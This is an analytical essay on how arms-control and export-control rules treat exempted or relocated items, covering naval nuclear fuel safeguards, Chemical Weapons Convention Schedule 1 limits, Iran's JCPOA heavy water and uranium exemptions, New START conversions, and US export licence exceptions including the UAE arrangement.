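No country had concluded an arrangement under this provision by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*. Australia and Brazil were still negotiating, and South Korea had just begun.

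Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but their fuel is weapon-grade uranium. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards* (Rauf, 2026) puts its enrichment at 93 to 97.3 per cent. The suppliers will deliver complete, welded power units whose fuel lasts for the life of the submarine. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or open the reactor cores.

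The partners told the IAEA's Board of Governors in June 2026 that talks were continuing, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. The two sides were discussing how to treat the new naval sites and where to draw the boundaries of the material balance area, the zone in which inspectors compare the nuclear material that enters with the material that leaves. Inspectors had already taken environmental samples and used complementary access, a right to visit places other than those where a state has declared nuclear material.

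Brazil's position is different. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency, ABACC, has its own version of the exemption in Article 13. That article names submarines and prototypes and provides for "special procedures" while the material is in use. Brazil is also developing its own reactor and plans to make its own low-enriched fuel, in plants all under IAEA and ABACC safeguards.

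The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes the talks with Brazil. Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted an arrangement and sent a proposal in May 2022. The agency visited the relevant facilities that autumn and offered its own concept, adapted to protect sensitive information. By September 2024 its inspectors had tested a procedure to compare the prototype reactor with its declared design without exposing secrets, which gives them some knowledge of the reactor before it is fuelled.

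The Brazilian navy is building that prototype on land at Iperó, in São Paulo state. The admiral in charge told BBC News Brasil that the submarine's completion date had slipped from 2024 to 2037, according to Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026). By July the defence ministry had moved delivery to 2038 at the earliest, the Russian arms-trade centre ЦАМТО reported in *Бразилия откладывает спуск на воду первой АПЛ, как минимум, до 2038 года* (2026). The arrangement may be needed well before then, because Article 13 also covers fuel for the prototype.

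### The dispute over the exemption

Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, summed up the partners' legal case in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). It argued that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any enrichment for purposes other than weapons, subject to safeguards. This argument is strong, since paragraph 14 refers explicitly to military activities that the treaty does not forbid. The partners also promise that the IAEA will be able to confirm that nobody has diverted the fuel, but that depends on an arrangement whose terms they have not yet agreed.

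Rauf objects mainly to the quantity of material involved. He expects the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes to put several thousand kilograms of high- and low-enriched uranium completely outside IAEA safeguards and accounting. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as enough for one bomb, so a tonne would be enough for 40. "Completely" is an overstatement, because paragraph 14 requires the state to keep reporting its total. But Rauf also warns that inspectors would lose continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets them connect one measurement of a batch to the next, and without that record they have only the state's figure.

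China objects to both the transfers and the way the agency is handling them. In November 2023 its ambassador, Li Song, told the Board that AUKUS was contrary to the NPT's purpose and showed a double standard. Li wanted member states to reach consensus before the three partners and the IAEA's staff settled anything. The Hong Kong news agency 中評社, in *中國推國際原子能機構討論美英澳核潛艇問題*, reported that Russia, Egypt, Algeria, Pakistan, Iran and Cuba also spoke of serious proliferation risks. Mayhew writes for the European Leadership Network that opponents have mainly asked for a special committee of the Board to negotiate a model arrangement.

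On 18 November 2026, China made the same demand about South Korea, which plans to make fuel at home from imported uranium enriched to 20 per cent or less. The United States replied that the agency already has authority to negotiate such arrangements, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. Paragraph 14 supports the American position, because it gives the task to "the Agency and the State". A consensus rule would also let any one member, including China, block Australia's submarines.

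China's argument about precedent is stronger. The first arrangement will probably influence all later ones, including those for states that other governments trust less than Australia. The partners have said that the finished text will go to the Board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board must approve the arrangement or can just take note of it.

IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told reporters in Seoul in April 2026 that inspectors must be able to check that the material is used only to power a submarine, The Korea Times reported. Paragraph 14 does not expressly give them that right. The agency can argue that it needs some check because safeguards stop only while the material is in the exempt activity. A navy can reply that the clause on classified knowledge protects its reactor from inspectors. Brazilian officials fear that inspections could reveal sensitive details,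 Correio Braziliense notes.

### One tonne for all permitted purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless the state intends it for a purpose the Convention does not prohibit and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. A waterworks can therefore hold chlorine to treat water, but the same chlorine would become a weapon if an army intended to put it in shells.

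The "purposes not prohibited" fall into four groups. Peaceful purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. Protective purposes include testing gas masks and antidotes. Military purposes, such as fuelling rockets, must not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare. The fourth group is law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Schedule 1 of the Convention lists the chemicals most closely linked to weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and stricter rules apply to them. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces these rules. A state may have Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, so law enforcement does not qualify. The amounts must be no larger than the purpose can justify. A state also may not hold more than one tonne at any time or acquire more than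 one tonne in any year.

The annual limit covers production, transfers from abroad and withdrawals from old chemical weapons stocks. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, a summary by the organisation that administers the Convention, describes it as a ceiling on production, which is narrower than the treaty text. Because the treaty also counts withdrawals, if a state took 300 kilograms of sarin out of a weapons stock and gave it to a defence laboratory, the move would bring the sarin under the cap and the full 300 kilograms would count towards both limits. This differs from paragraph 14, under which uranium leaves safeguards when its use changes to the exempt purpose.

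Moving a Schedule 1 chemical between two bodies in the same country does not change the national total. Sending it abroad lowers the sender's stock and counts towards the recipient's limits. A state may send it only to another party to the Convention, and both states must notify the OPCW's Technical Secretariat at least 30 days before the transfer. The only exception to this notice period is for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a toxin that laboratories use in diagnosis, which states can report as late as the time of transfer. Each state also reports the quantity, recipient and purpose of each of the year's transfers within 90 days of the year's end.

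The recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state, so a friendly country cannot act as an intermediary and only the two governments that gave notice can lawfully have that batch. The wording appears to let the recipient return it to the sender.

The annex also limits production. Most of it must take place at a single small-scale facility in each state, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the vessels above 5 litres may total no more than 500 litres. One other plant may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and further plants may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine. Inspectors visit all of these sites and can install instruments. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare their production. Their output still counts towards the one-tonne limit, but a hundred laboratories making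 99 grams each could produce 9.9 kilograms a year without declaring any of it to inspectors.

### The law-enforcement exemption

The Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids riot-control agents as a method of warfare. According to the treaty text at omb.report, these agents cause sensory irritation or physical disablement that disappears soon after exposure ends. States declare which agents they hold for riot control but not the quantities. The one-tonne limit does not apply, so the only limit is the general rule that the amount held must be consistent with its use for riot control.

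For years governments disagreed about whether "law enforcement" also covered drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl and other strong anaesthetics. In 2002 Russian forces pumped such a drug into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Nobody can control how much of an aerosol each person breathes in, and a dose that puts one person to sleep may kill another.

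In December 2021 the Convention's member states decided by a vote, over Russian opposition, that spreading such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. So a police force that stocks fentanyl spray for sieges can no longer rely on the exemption, and the spray would be a chemical weapon under Article II, though a hospital can still keep the same drug for its patients. The decision narrowed the permitted purpose but did not limit how much anyone may hold, so an inspector who found a large store of fentanyl would still have to work out what it was for.

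### A change of mind after ten years

The table shows what inspectors could know at each stage of two hypothetical cases. In the first, a state puts 200 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium into a submarine reactor, runs the reactor for ten years and then decides to build a bomb. In the second, a state makes sarin for testing gas masks, declares it correctly for ten years and then decides to put it in shells.

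| Stage | Submarine fuel | Sarin |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exempt use | The amount, if the uranium passes through safeguarded plants; for an imported sealed reactor, probably the supplier's figure | The plant's design and equipment, which the state must declare 180 days before a new plant opens |
| During the ten years | The total quantity and composition the state reports, plus whatever checks the arrangement allows | Yearly figures for sarin made, used, shipped and stored, with inspections of the plant |
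| When the state changes its mind | Nothing | Nothing |
| When it acts | Possible signs of work at other sites | A shortage at the plant, or a shipment in a later declaration |

Even an honest report on the submarine fuel is hard to check afterwards, because a reactor burns uranium-235 as it runs, roughly 1.2 grams for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. Over ten years, a difference of about 6 megawatts in average power changes the amount left by some 25 kilograms, enough for one bomb. Average power depends on how fast and how often the submarine sailed, which navies keep secret. If the state instead returned the fuel to civilian use, safeguards would resume at once, but inspectors would have the same trouble matching what came back with what went in.

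An intact seal on the reactor would largely solve this problem, if the arrangement let inspectors see the seal. To make a bomb, the state would have to cut the reactor open and separate the uranium in a chemical plant. Inspectors are more likely to detect that plant than the decision to build it. In Australia, they can look for one using complementary access and environmental sampling. Brazil's low-enriched fuel would need further enrichment before use in a weapon, and its declared enrichment plants are under safeguards. However, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, Brazil has no Additional Protocol, the supplementary agreement that gives inspectors complementary access. A hidden plant would be harder to find there.

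The state could also leave the NPT on three months' notice. Its safeguards agreement lasts only while it is a party to the treaty, so its duty under that agreement to report the fuel would end too.

Inspectors have more information in the sarin case because the yearly declarations show consumption. If a state made 50 kilograms a year and used 5 on gas masks, its stock would reach 450 kilograms after ten years. That is well below one tonne but hard to justify by the declared purpose, and other governments could question it long before the state decided to use the sarin in weapons. A state with a small stock would give them less reason to ask, but it would also have less sarin to put in shells.

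Shipments inside the country are a weak point because they need no advance notice. If the plant sent sarin to an army depot on 2 January 2027, the state would not have to declare it until the end of March 2028. An inspection of the plant might reveal the missing stock sooner. The annex's routine inspections cover places that make Schedule 1 chemicals, so another government would have to request a challenge inspection to have a depot that only stored them inspected.

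Inspectors would have almost nothing to compare for tear gas. An army that borrowed canisters from the police and used them in battle would violate the Convention, but every figure its government had declared could still be correct.

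## When a moved or converted item stops counting: Iran's heavy water and US bombers

A government that claims an exemption for submarine fuel or tear gas keeps the material. Other items stop counting because their holder sells them, ships them away or alters them. Relinquishment is the point at which the holder has given up enough of its hold on an item for the item to stop counting.

A holder can give up title to an item (legal ownership), give up custody of it (physical possession), or only change its location. The owner of a pawned watch, for example, keeps title but gives the pawnbroker custody, and can get the watch back by repaying the loan. Reversibility is how easily the holder could recover a moved item or restore an altered one. If a rule tests only one of these four things, an item can drop out of the count even though the holder can still use it.

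### The two limits in the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015), which reproduces its text. The limits took effect on 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day.

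One of them concerned heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. A heavy-water reactor can run on natural, unenriched uranium and produce plutonium suitable for bombs. Iran had an unfinished one at Arak. The deal estimates Iran's "needs" at 130 tonnes of heavy water until a redesigned Arak reactor starts up, and 90 tonnes afterwards. For 15 years, Iran must offer any excess for export and deliver it to "the international buyer". The text doesn't cover what happens if nobody wants to buy it.

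The uranium limit is firmer. For 15 years, Iran may hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. Uranium makes up about 238/352 of the compound's weight, so the limit equals roughly 203 kilograms of uranium. Iran must either dilute any surplus to the natural enrichment level, which requires no buyer, or sell it abroad in return for natural uranium.

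Russian-made fuel assemblies for Russian-supplied reactors have been exempt from the 300-kilogram uranium limit from the start, as has certified fuel from other foreign suppliers. Fuel made in Iran is exempt only if a working group agrees that Iran could not readily turn it back into hexafluoride.

### Heavy water in Oman

At the start of 2016, Iran had about 180 tonnes of heavy water and no buyer for the surplus. On 14 January, two days before the limits took effect on Implementation Day, the JCPOA Joint Commission, on which all the parties sat, approved a workaround. *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) required Iran to move everything above 130 tonnes out of the country before Implementation Day. The surplus would stay abroad under IAEA verification, "in anticipation of the expeditious sale and delivery to international buyers".

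The decision replaced the requirement to deliver the heavy water to a buyer with a test of where it was located. The decision set no deadline for a sale and did not say who should own or guard the heavy water until then. Its wording covered only the surplus that existed before Implementation Day, but Iran sent later surpluses to Oman in the same way.

The table follows *Heavy Water Loophole in the Iran Deal* (Albright and Stricker, 2016), which took the Iranian figures from IAEA reports. The first shipment of 50 tonnes does not appear in those reports. All figures are in tonnes.

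| Date in 2016 | In Iran | In Oman | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 130.9 | 50 | 180.9 |
| 24 February, after a shipment of 20 | 110.9 | 70 | 180.9 |
| 9 May | 116.7 | 70 | 186.7 |
| 30 August, after a US purchase of 32 | 126.5 | 38 | 164.5 |
| 8 November | 130.1 | 0 to 38 | 130.1 to 168.1 |

The range in the last row reflects uncertainty about when Russia took delivery of the remaining 38 tonnes.

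Iran exceeded the limit inside its own territory twice that year, by 0.9 tonnes in February and 0.1 tonnes in November. The second overshoot was smaller but drew more criticism because Iran had warning of it. According to the IAEA (2016), the stock reached 130.0 tonnes on 25 October, and its Director General raised concerns with the head of Iran's nuclear programme on 2 November. Six days later the stock was 130.1 tonnes.

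The agency checked the shipments with different degrees of care. Its February report said that Iran had sent 20 tonnes abroad, but FDD's *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016) pointed out a footnote saying that inspectors had yet to verify the quantity. In November, inspectors measured and sealed 11 tonnes before it left Iran on the 19th, then measured it again at its destination on 6 December. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) then reported that the transfer had brought the stock below 130 tonnes. It did not mention a sale, and the heavy water only had to be outside Iran for the agency to stop counting it.

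The shipment gave Iran room to keep producing heavy water. Albright and Stricker calculate that the Arak plant made 0.075 tonnes a day, or about 27 tonnes a year. At that rate, a stock of 119.1 tonnes would take almost five months to reach 130 tonnes again.

### The critics and the governments

David Albright, a former IAEA inspector, and Andrea Stricker of the Institute for Science and International Security argued that Iran owned and controlled the heavy water in Oman, so the stocks in both countries should count toward Iran's limit. On that basis, Iran was more than 50 tonnes over the limit in May 2016. They estimated that without storage abroad, Iran would have had to dilute 70 to 75 tonnes with ordinary water or halt production.

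The US government took a milder view. State Department spokesman Mark Toner said of the November overshoot that Iran had "made no effort to hide this", according to Trend's *Iran plans to ship out excess heavy water noted in watchdog report* (2016). Washington and its allies welcomed the shipment of 11 tonnes. But according to Murphey's *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Confirms Iran Shipped Sensitive Material Abroad* (2016), they also held that Oman was not the final destination and that a foreign buyer still had to take delivery. On their reading, shipping the heavy water to Oman brought Iran back under the limit but did not fulfil its duty to export. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) noted in Iran's favour that the country had quickly corrected both overshoots when confronted.

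The critics had the better reading of the original text, because paragraph 14 requires delivery to a buyer and heavy water in storage has none. Other parties eventually bought most of the surplus, in effect becoming the buyers that the deal assumed would exist. The United States bought 32 tonnes and Russia apparently bought 38. According to Albright and Stricker, neither country needed it. They report that the US Energy Department had a use for only six tonnes, at its Oak Ridge site, and cancelled a contract with a Canadian supplier to take the Iranian heavy water instead.

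The stock in Oman was less dangerous than its size suggests. Iran could have shipped it back across a narrow sea, but heavy water does not produce plutonium without a reactor. By then, the original reactor vessel at Arak was full of concrete and the redesigned reactor did not exist. The stock would have mattered more if Iran had left the deal and built a new reactor of the old type.

### Uranium declared unrecoverable

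Albright and Stricker first made their case in September 2016 in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, which reported that the Joint Commission had secretly exempted several things from the deal's limits, including uranium in waste. The paper quoted an official as saying that without the exemptions, some Iranian facilities would have broken the limits on Implementation Day. The Obama administration rejected the charge. According to Fox News, an official denied that Washington and the other parties had let Iran "skirt" its commitments or ever would. The Institute for Science and International Security's reply, *In Response to Reactions Over Our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, noted that the administration had not refuted the existence of the exemptions.

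The documents came out in December. The IAEA's *Communication datée du 21 décembre 2016 envoyée à l'Agence* (2017) reproduces eight of them, with a covering letter from the European Union that describes them as clarifications. One is a decision of 6 January 2016 that leaves the following outside Iran's uranium stockpile:

- low-enriched uranium in solid, liquid or sludge waste, if it is "unrecoverable" and Iran builds no plant able to recover it for 15 years
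- traces of uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent that contaminate laboratories
- laboratory standards and samples, including calibration devices with up to 6 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 5 per cent and up to 1 kilogram enriched to nearly 20 per cent

Albright and Stricker were therefore right about the exemptions. "Clarification" is also a generous term for what the Commission did. Under the deal, whether Iran could readily reconvert uranium matters only for fuel made in Iran, but the Commission extended that idea to waste.

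A larger exemption followed on 10 January 2017. Iran had mothballed a plant that turned hexafluoride into oxide powder, and the enriched uranium left in its pipes and tanks counted towards the 300-kilogram allowance. Albright and Stricker estimated this residue at roughly 100 to 200 kilograms.

The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017) set out a procedure for removing uranium stuck in the equipment from the count. Iran would feed depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, through the equipment until the material coming out was no more enriched than natural uranium. Once the IAEA verified this, the uranium still inside would be treated as unrecoverable. Iran again promised not to build a recovery plant for 15 years. The residue and the output were also exempt during the work, for up to 120 days, and Iran had to dilute any enriched output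 within that time.

The procedure has a weakness because inspectors measure what comes out of the pipes, while the exemption covers what stays in them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* warned that the mixing might be incomplete, which would leave enriched uranium that Iran could recover if it built a suitable facility. The exemption immediately lowered the count. According to Ynet, Iran had recently come close to the limit, but the IAEA's next figures showed about half the permitted amount.

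How much this matters depends on what Iran could do with the residue. A hundred kilograms of uranium at 3.5 per cent contains 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235, about a seventh of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA associates with one bomb. Iran would have had to recover all of it and enrich it much further. The residue also stayed under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors might have noticed a recovery effort. Albright and Stricker reply that a government racing for a bomb might recover the uranium even if doing so would be pointless in normal times. The uranium was therefore "unrecoverable" only in the sense that recovery was not worthwhile for a government that kept to the deal.

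The United States left the deal in 2018, and the deal did not survive. By November 2019, Iran had 131.5 tonnes of heavy water, according to the IAEA (2019). The EEAS's *Nuclear Agreement* records that the United Nations and the European Union have since reimposed sanctions.

### Stricter tests in the same deal

The negotiators were more demanding about other equipment. EEAS's *Annex I*, the European Union's copy of the nuclear commitments, required Iran to remove the calandria, the vessel that holds the core, from the Arak reactor and fill the calandria's openings with concrete. Iran kept title and custody, and the vessel stayed in the country. It stopped counting because the IAEA could verify that it was unusable for any future nuclear purpose. The IAEA (2016) confirmed that Iran had done this by Implementation Day. Iran could still have made another vessel, so the annex separately forbade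 it to continue building the reactor to its original design.

Surplus centrifuges were a milder case. Iran was allowed to operate 5,060 of its oldest type at its Natanz plant and had to store the rest there under continuous IAEA monitoring. The stored machines still belonged to Iran and still worked, and Iran was allowed to use them to replace failed centrifuges one for one. Iran could have reinstalled more than that, but inspectors would probably have seen it.

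Iran kept the right to take back some of its most sensitive material after sending it abroad. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2015) dealt with unfinished fuel plates and targets that contained uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent and were meant for a research reactor in Tehran. Iran exchanged them for natural uranium but could have them back in batches of at most 5 kilograms of uranium oxide. Before each new batch, the IAEA had to verify that Iran had made the previous one into finished fuel or targets and had irradiated them, which makes them harder to handle. The heavy water decision did not specify such terms for return.

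### Launch tubes and bombers under New START

The United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 2010. From February 2018 it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A launcher is a missile silo or a single launch tube on a submarine. An empty tube counted towards the 800 as long as it could still fire a ballistic missile.

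A state could remove a launcher from the count by destroying it or by converting it so that it could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. The US Navy sealed four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 submarines, which cut the number of tubes counted from 336 to 280. The air force also modified 41 B-52H bombers so that they could not deliver nuclear weapons, according to The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt*. The submarines stayed in nuclear service with their remaining tubes, and the modified bombers could still carry conventional weapons.

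These conversions brought the United States exactly to the limit. On 1 March 2019, 800 of its launchers and bombers counted, including 280 submarine launchers (U.S. State Department, 2019). With the 56 converted tubes and 41 converted bombers included, the total would have been 897.

Reversing the conversions would not have put the United States over the other two limits. On the same figures, it had 656 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,365 deployed warheads. Each nuclear bomber counted as one deployed bomber and one warhead, so restoring all 41 would have raised these totals to at most 697 and 1,406. The sealed tubes held no missiles, so they would have counted only as non-deployed launchers.

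Russia's Foreign Ministry said it "can't confirm" American compliance because the United States had not let it verify the conversions as the treaty required, according to Fox News' *Russia challenges US compliance with nuclear arms treaty*. A Russian letter to American lawmakers, reported in *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019), said Moscow had been unable to confirm the changes to the submarine launchers since 2015. In 2021 the ministry called the removal of the tubes and bombers from the count a "unilateral exclusion", according to Space War's *Russia publishes nuclear arms numbers, accuses US of misleading data*. It also objected to the omission of four missile silos. Counting all of these would have brought the American total to 901.

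According to The Hill's *Russia accuses US of exceeding New START arms control limit*, the United States answered that it was complying with the treaty and that the launchers and bombers were no longer nuclear capable. Russia cared not only about their condition at the time but also about how quickly the United States could make them nuclear capable again.

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START controversies* (2018), an independent analysis, largely supports Russia's position on the tubes. Restoring one would mean replacing the gas generator, which ejects the missile, and unbolting a cover. The analysis acknowledges that this may not be trivial, but argues that a tube that can still be used should count as a non-deployed launcher. Its recommendation is to pour concrete into the tubes "or do something similar". It offers only a guess that the B-52 conversions were reversible too.

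The treaty gave each side the right to confirm the results of the other's conversions but did not expressly require that it be satisfied with them. The analysis infers such a requirement from the purpose of the rule. This is reasonable, since a right to confirm means little if the findings have no effect. But the requirement would also let either side hold up the other's conversions by refusing to be satisfied. The two governments never settled the question.

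The sealed tubes were a real reserve. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) estimated that one submarine, the USS Alaska, had recently carried 88 warheads on 20 missiles. At that loading, 56 more missiles would carry about 246 warheads. The United States also had enough missiles to fill the tubes, since the 2019 data list 239 that were not deployed.

By the treaty's end, the United States could not check Russian conversions either. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the US State Department complained that Washington had lost a principal means of learning which arms Russia had eliminated or converted, and it declined to certify Russian compliance. New START expired on 5 February 2026, so it no longer prevents the US Navy from reopening the tubes. According to the Federation of American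 Scientists' *The Aftermath*, no agreement replaced the treaty, and both countries could add warheads fairly quickly.

### West Germany's Pershing 1a missiles

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which would eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. West Germany's air force owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, which fell within that range. The United States held the nuclear warheads for these missiles, so neither country could have used them in a nuclear strike without the other.

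The Soviet Union wanted the German missiles included because their warheads were American. The United States replied that the talks were bilateral and did not cover an ally's weapons. Both descriptions were accurate. The 72 missiles were excluded because they were counted by who owned the missile, and they would have been included if counted by who held the warhead.

Chancellor Helmut Kohl broke the deadlock on 26 August 1987 by announcing that West Germany would not modernise its Pershing 1a missiles and would dismantle them once the two superpowers had eliminated their own, provided that they ratified the treaty and kept to its timetable. The treaty, signed that December, covered the US-owned Pershing 1a missiles but not the German ones. Germany had scrapped its missiles by the end of 1991. The Soviet Union got the result it wanted, but not a rule that would have applied to any later ally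 with a similar arrangement.

### How the tests compare

The table shows what each holder gave up and what it would have taken to undo the change.

| Item | Title | Custody and location | What reversal required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy water before sale | Iran | In Oman; under Iran's control, according to its critics | A shipment back to Iran |
| Tehran reactor fuel plates | Exchanged for natural uranium | Abroad | IAEA checks before each batch returned |
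| Surplus centrifuges | Iran | In Iran, under IAEA monitoring | Reinstallation, probably in view of inspectors |
| Arak reactor vessel | Iran | In Iran | A new vessel |
| Uranium in waste and pipes | Iran | In Iran, under IAEA safeguards | A recovery plant that Iran had promised not to build |
| Sealed submarine tubes | United States | On the same submarines | A new gas generator and removal of the cover |

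A test based on legal ownership would have counted the heavy water until it was sold. It would have worked poorly for the reactor vessel, which Iran still owned but could not use, and it did not account for the American role in the Pershing 1a. A seller can also keep much of the use of an item after selling it to a close ally.

Location was the easiest thing to verify because inspectors could weigh heavy water on both sides of a border without judging anyone's intentions. But the location test did not show whether Iran had given up the heavy water, and it allowed production to continue.

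Reversibility comes closest to what the other side wants to know, but the parties need to agree on a threshold, because almost any conversion can be undone with enough time and money. A Soviet workshop could probably have turned uncounted MT-LB-AT vehicles back into troop carriers. A rule could require, for instance, that restoration take at least a year and involve work that inspectors could see. New START set no minimum time for restoring the submarine tubes.

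It also matters who decides that an item has passed the test. In Iran, the IAEA verified the concrete and the shipments, so neither side had to take the other's word. Under New START, Russia was the only outside judge of an American conversion, and it had its own reasons to dispute it.

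## Governments, approved buyers and subsidiaries in export control

The United States kept the submarine tubes it sealed, but in export control the goods leave the seller's hands, so the rules depend heavily on who receives them. If a government agency, a vetted factory and a blacklisted company all order the same machine, the blacklisted company may be the only one refused. Exemptions for favoured buyers rarely limit quantity, so the main safeguards are the definition of who qualifies and the restrictions on passing goods on.

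### Government bodies

A US licence exception called GOV allows many shipments to governments without a licence. Section 740.11 of the export regulations, *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (eCFR), sets out the exception. On the US side, it covers all civilian and military departments and government-owned corporations, but not the American Red Cross or international organisations to which the United States belongs.

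An agency may receive goods under this exception only for its official use or for a lawful programme with a foreign government or international organisation. Its support contractors qualify if they work in a government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision, but private security contractors do not. The exception does not apply when an agency merely forwards goods to someone outside the government. Otherwise, a company could avoid a licence by ordering through a cooperative agency.

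Foreign agencies qualify if they belong to a "cooperating" national government. The cooperating governments are those of Singapore, Taiwan and most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. The definition of a foreign agency does not mention government-owned corporations. An international civil body qualifies only if all its members are cooperating governments, so the European Space Agency qualifies but the World Bank does not. Nuclear items and the most sensitive military technology still need a licence.

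A company that exports goods on behalf of a US agency must get any authorisation the rules require before the goods go to a different user or are put to a different use. It needs no authorisation if the goods have been destroyed or "rendered useless beyond the possibility of restoration". The sealed submarine tubes would have failed that test. The exception for cooperating governments has no resale clause, but it covers only goods for official use, so an agency that sold a machine to a private firm could no longer rely on it.

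Under the exception for international inspectors, the IAEA may take goods to any country for its inspections if it keeps control of them and returns them when they become obsolete. Nationals of countries that the US government lists as supporters of terrorism need BIS's permission to use certain computers upgraded with parts shipped under the exception, even remotely. This condition predates BIS's November 2026 restrictions on rented chips.

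### Validated end-users

A private company in China or India can obtain similar treatment if US officials approve it in advance. Under the validated end-user programme, which BIS created in 2007, suppliers can ship eligible goods to a named company at named facilities without a separate licence each time. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, among others, examines the company's record, its ties to other firms and its willingness to accept visits by US officials.

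BIS's rules for the programme limit a plant in China to civil uses, while a plant in India may also use the goods for military purposes. The company may use or consume the goods at its own facility or one it effectively controls, and may transfer them only as BIS authorises. It must promptly report any material change in the facts on which officials approved it.

In 2023 the Biden administration widened the validated end-user (VEU) programme so that a few foreign chipmakers could import most American equipment for their plants in China without individual licences. BIS withdrew the privilege effective 31 December 2025. The Federal Register's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) lists three companies: Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). SK Hynix had already bought the Dalian plant from Intel, but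 the list still used the former owner's name. TSMC's plant in Nanjing lost its status on the same date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS complained that no American-owned plant had the same exemption, but it did not accuse the foreign-owned plants of passing equipment on. "Loophole" is therefore a misleading word for an exemption that officials deliberately granted to companies they had vetted. BIS had a better argument about capability, because advanced tools in a Korean-owned plant still add to chipmaking capacity in China. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running but not equipment to expand or upgrade them.

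The change gave Washington more control, but BIS expected it to add about 1,000 licence applications a year. Samsung and SK Hynix then received annual licences for 2026, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* (2025). Wang's *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Washington was holding back approval for American tools that SK Hynix needed at Dalian, complicating the company's planned US$45 billion memory-chip investment in New York.

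### The Emirates' approved buyers

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) received a more generous arrangement on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts the UAE government and a list of companies. Most of them can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exception for many military items, satellites and industrial goods.

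| Recipient | Advanced chips without a licence? | STA? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| UAE state-owned corporations and government contractors | Only if BIS approves them by name | Only if BIS approves them by name |

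Under the rule, Amazon's approval extends to its subsidiaries, but a ministry's approval does not extend to corporations the state owns, so the government cannot create an exempt buyer by founding a company. G42 and Core42 must apply again if they have not become US companies by April 2027. The rule includes no test for whether they have done so, and a change of nationality on paper would leave their servers where they are.

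A buyer may pass goods on without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are approved. G42 would need a licence to give its chips to a private hospital in Abu Dhabi. It could give them to the defence ministry without one, unless a general ban on dangerous uses applied. An unapproved trading company may buy or forward the goods along the way. The rule does not cap how much an approved buyer may receive.

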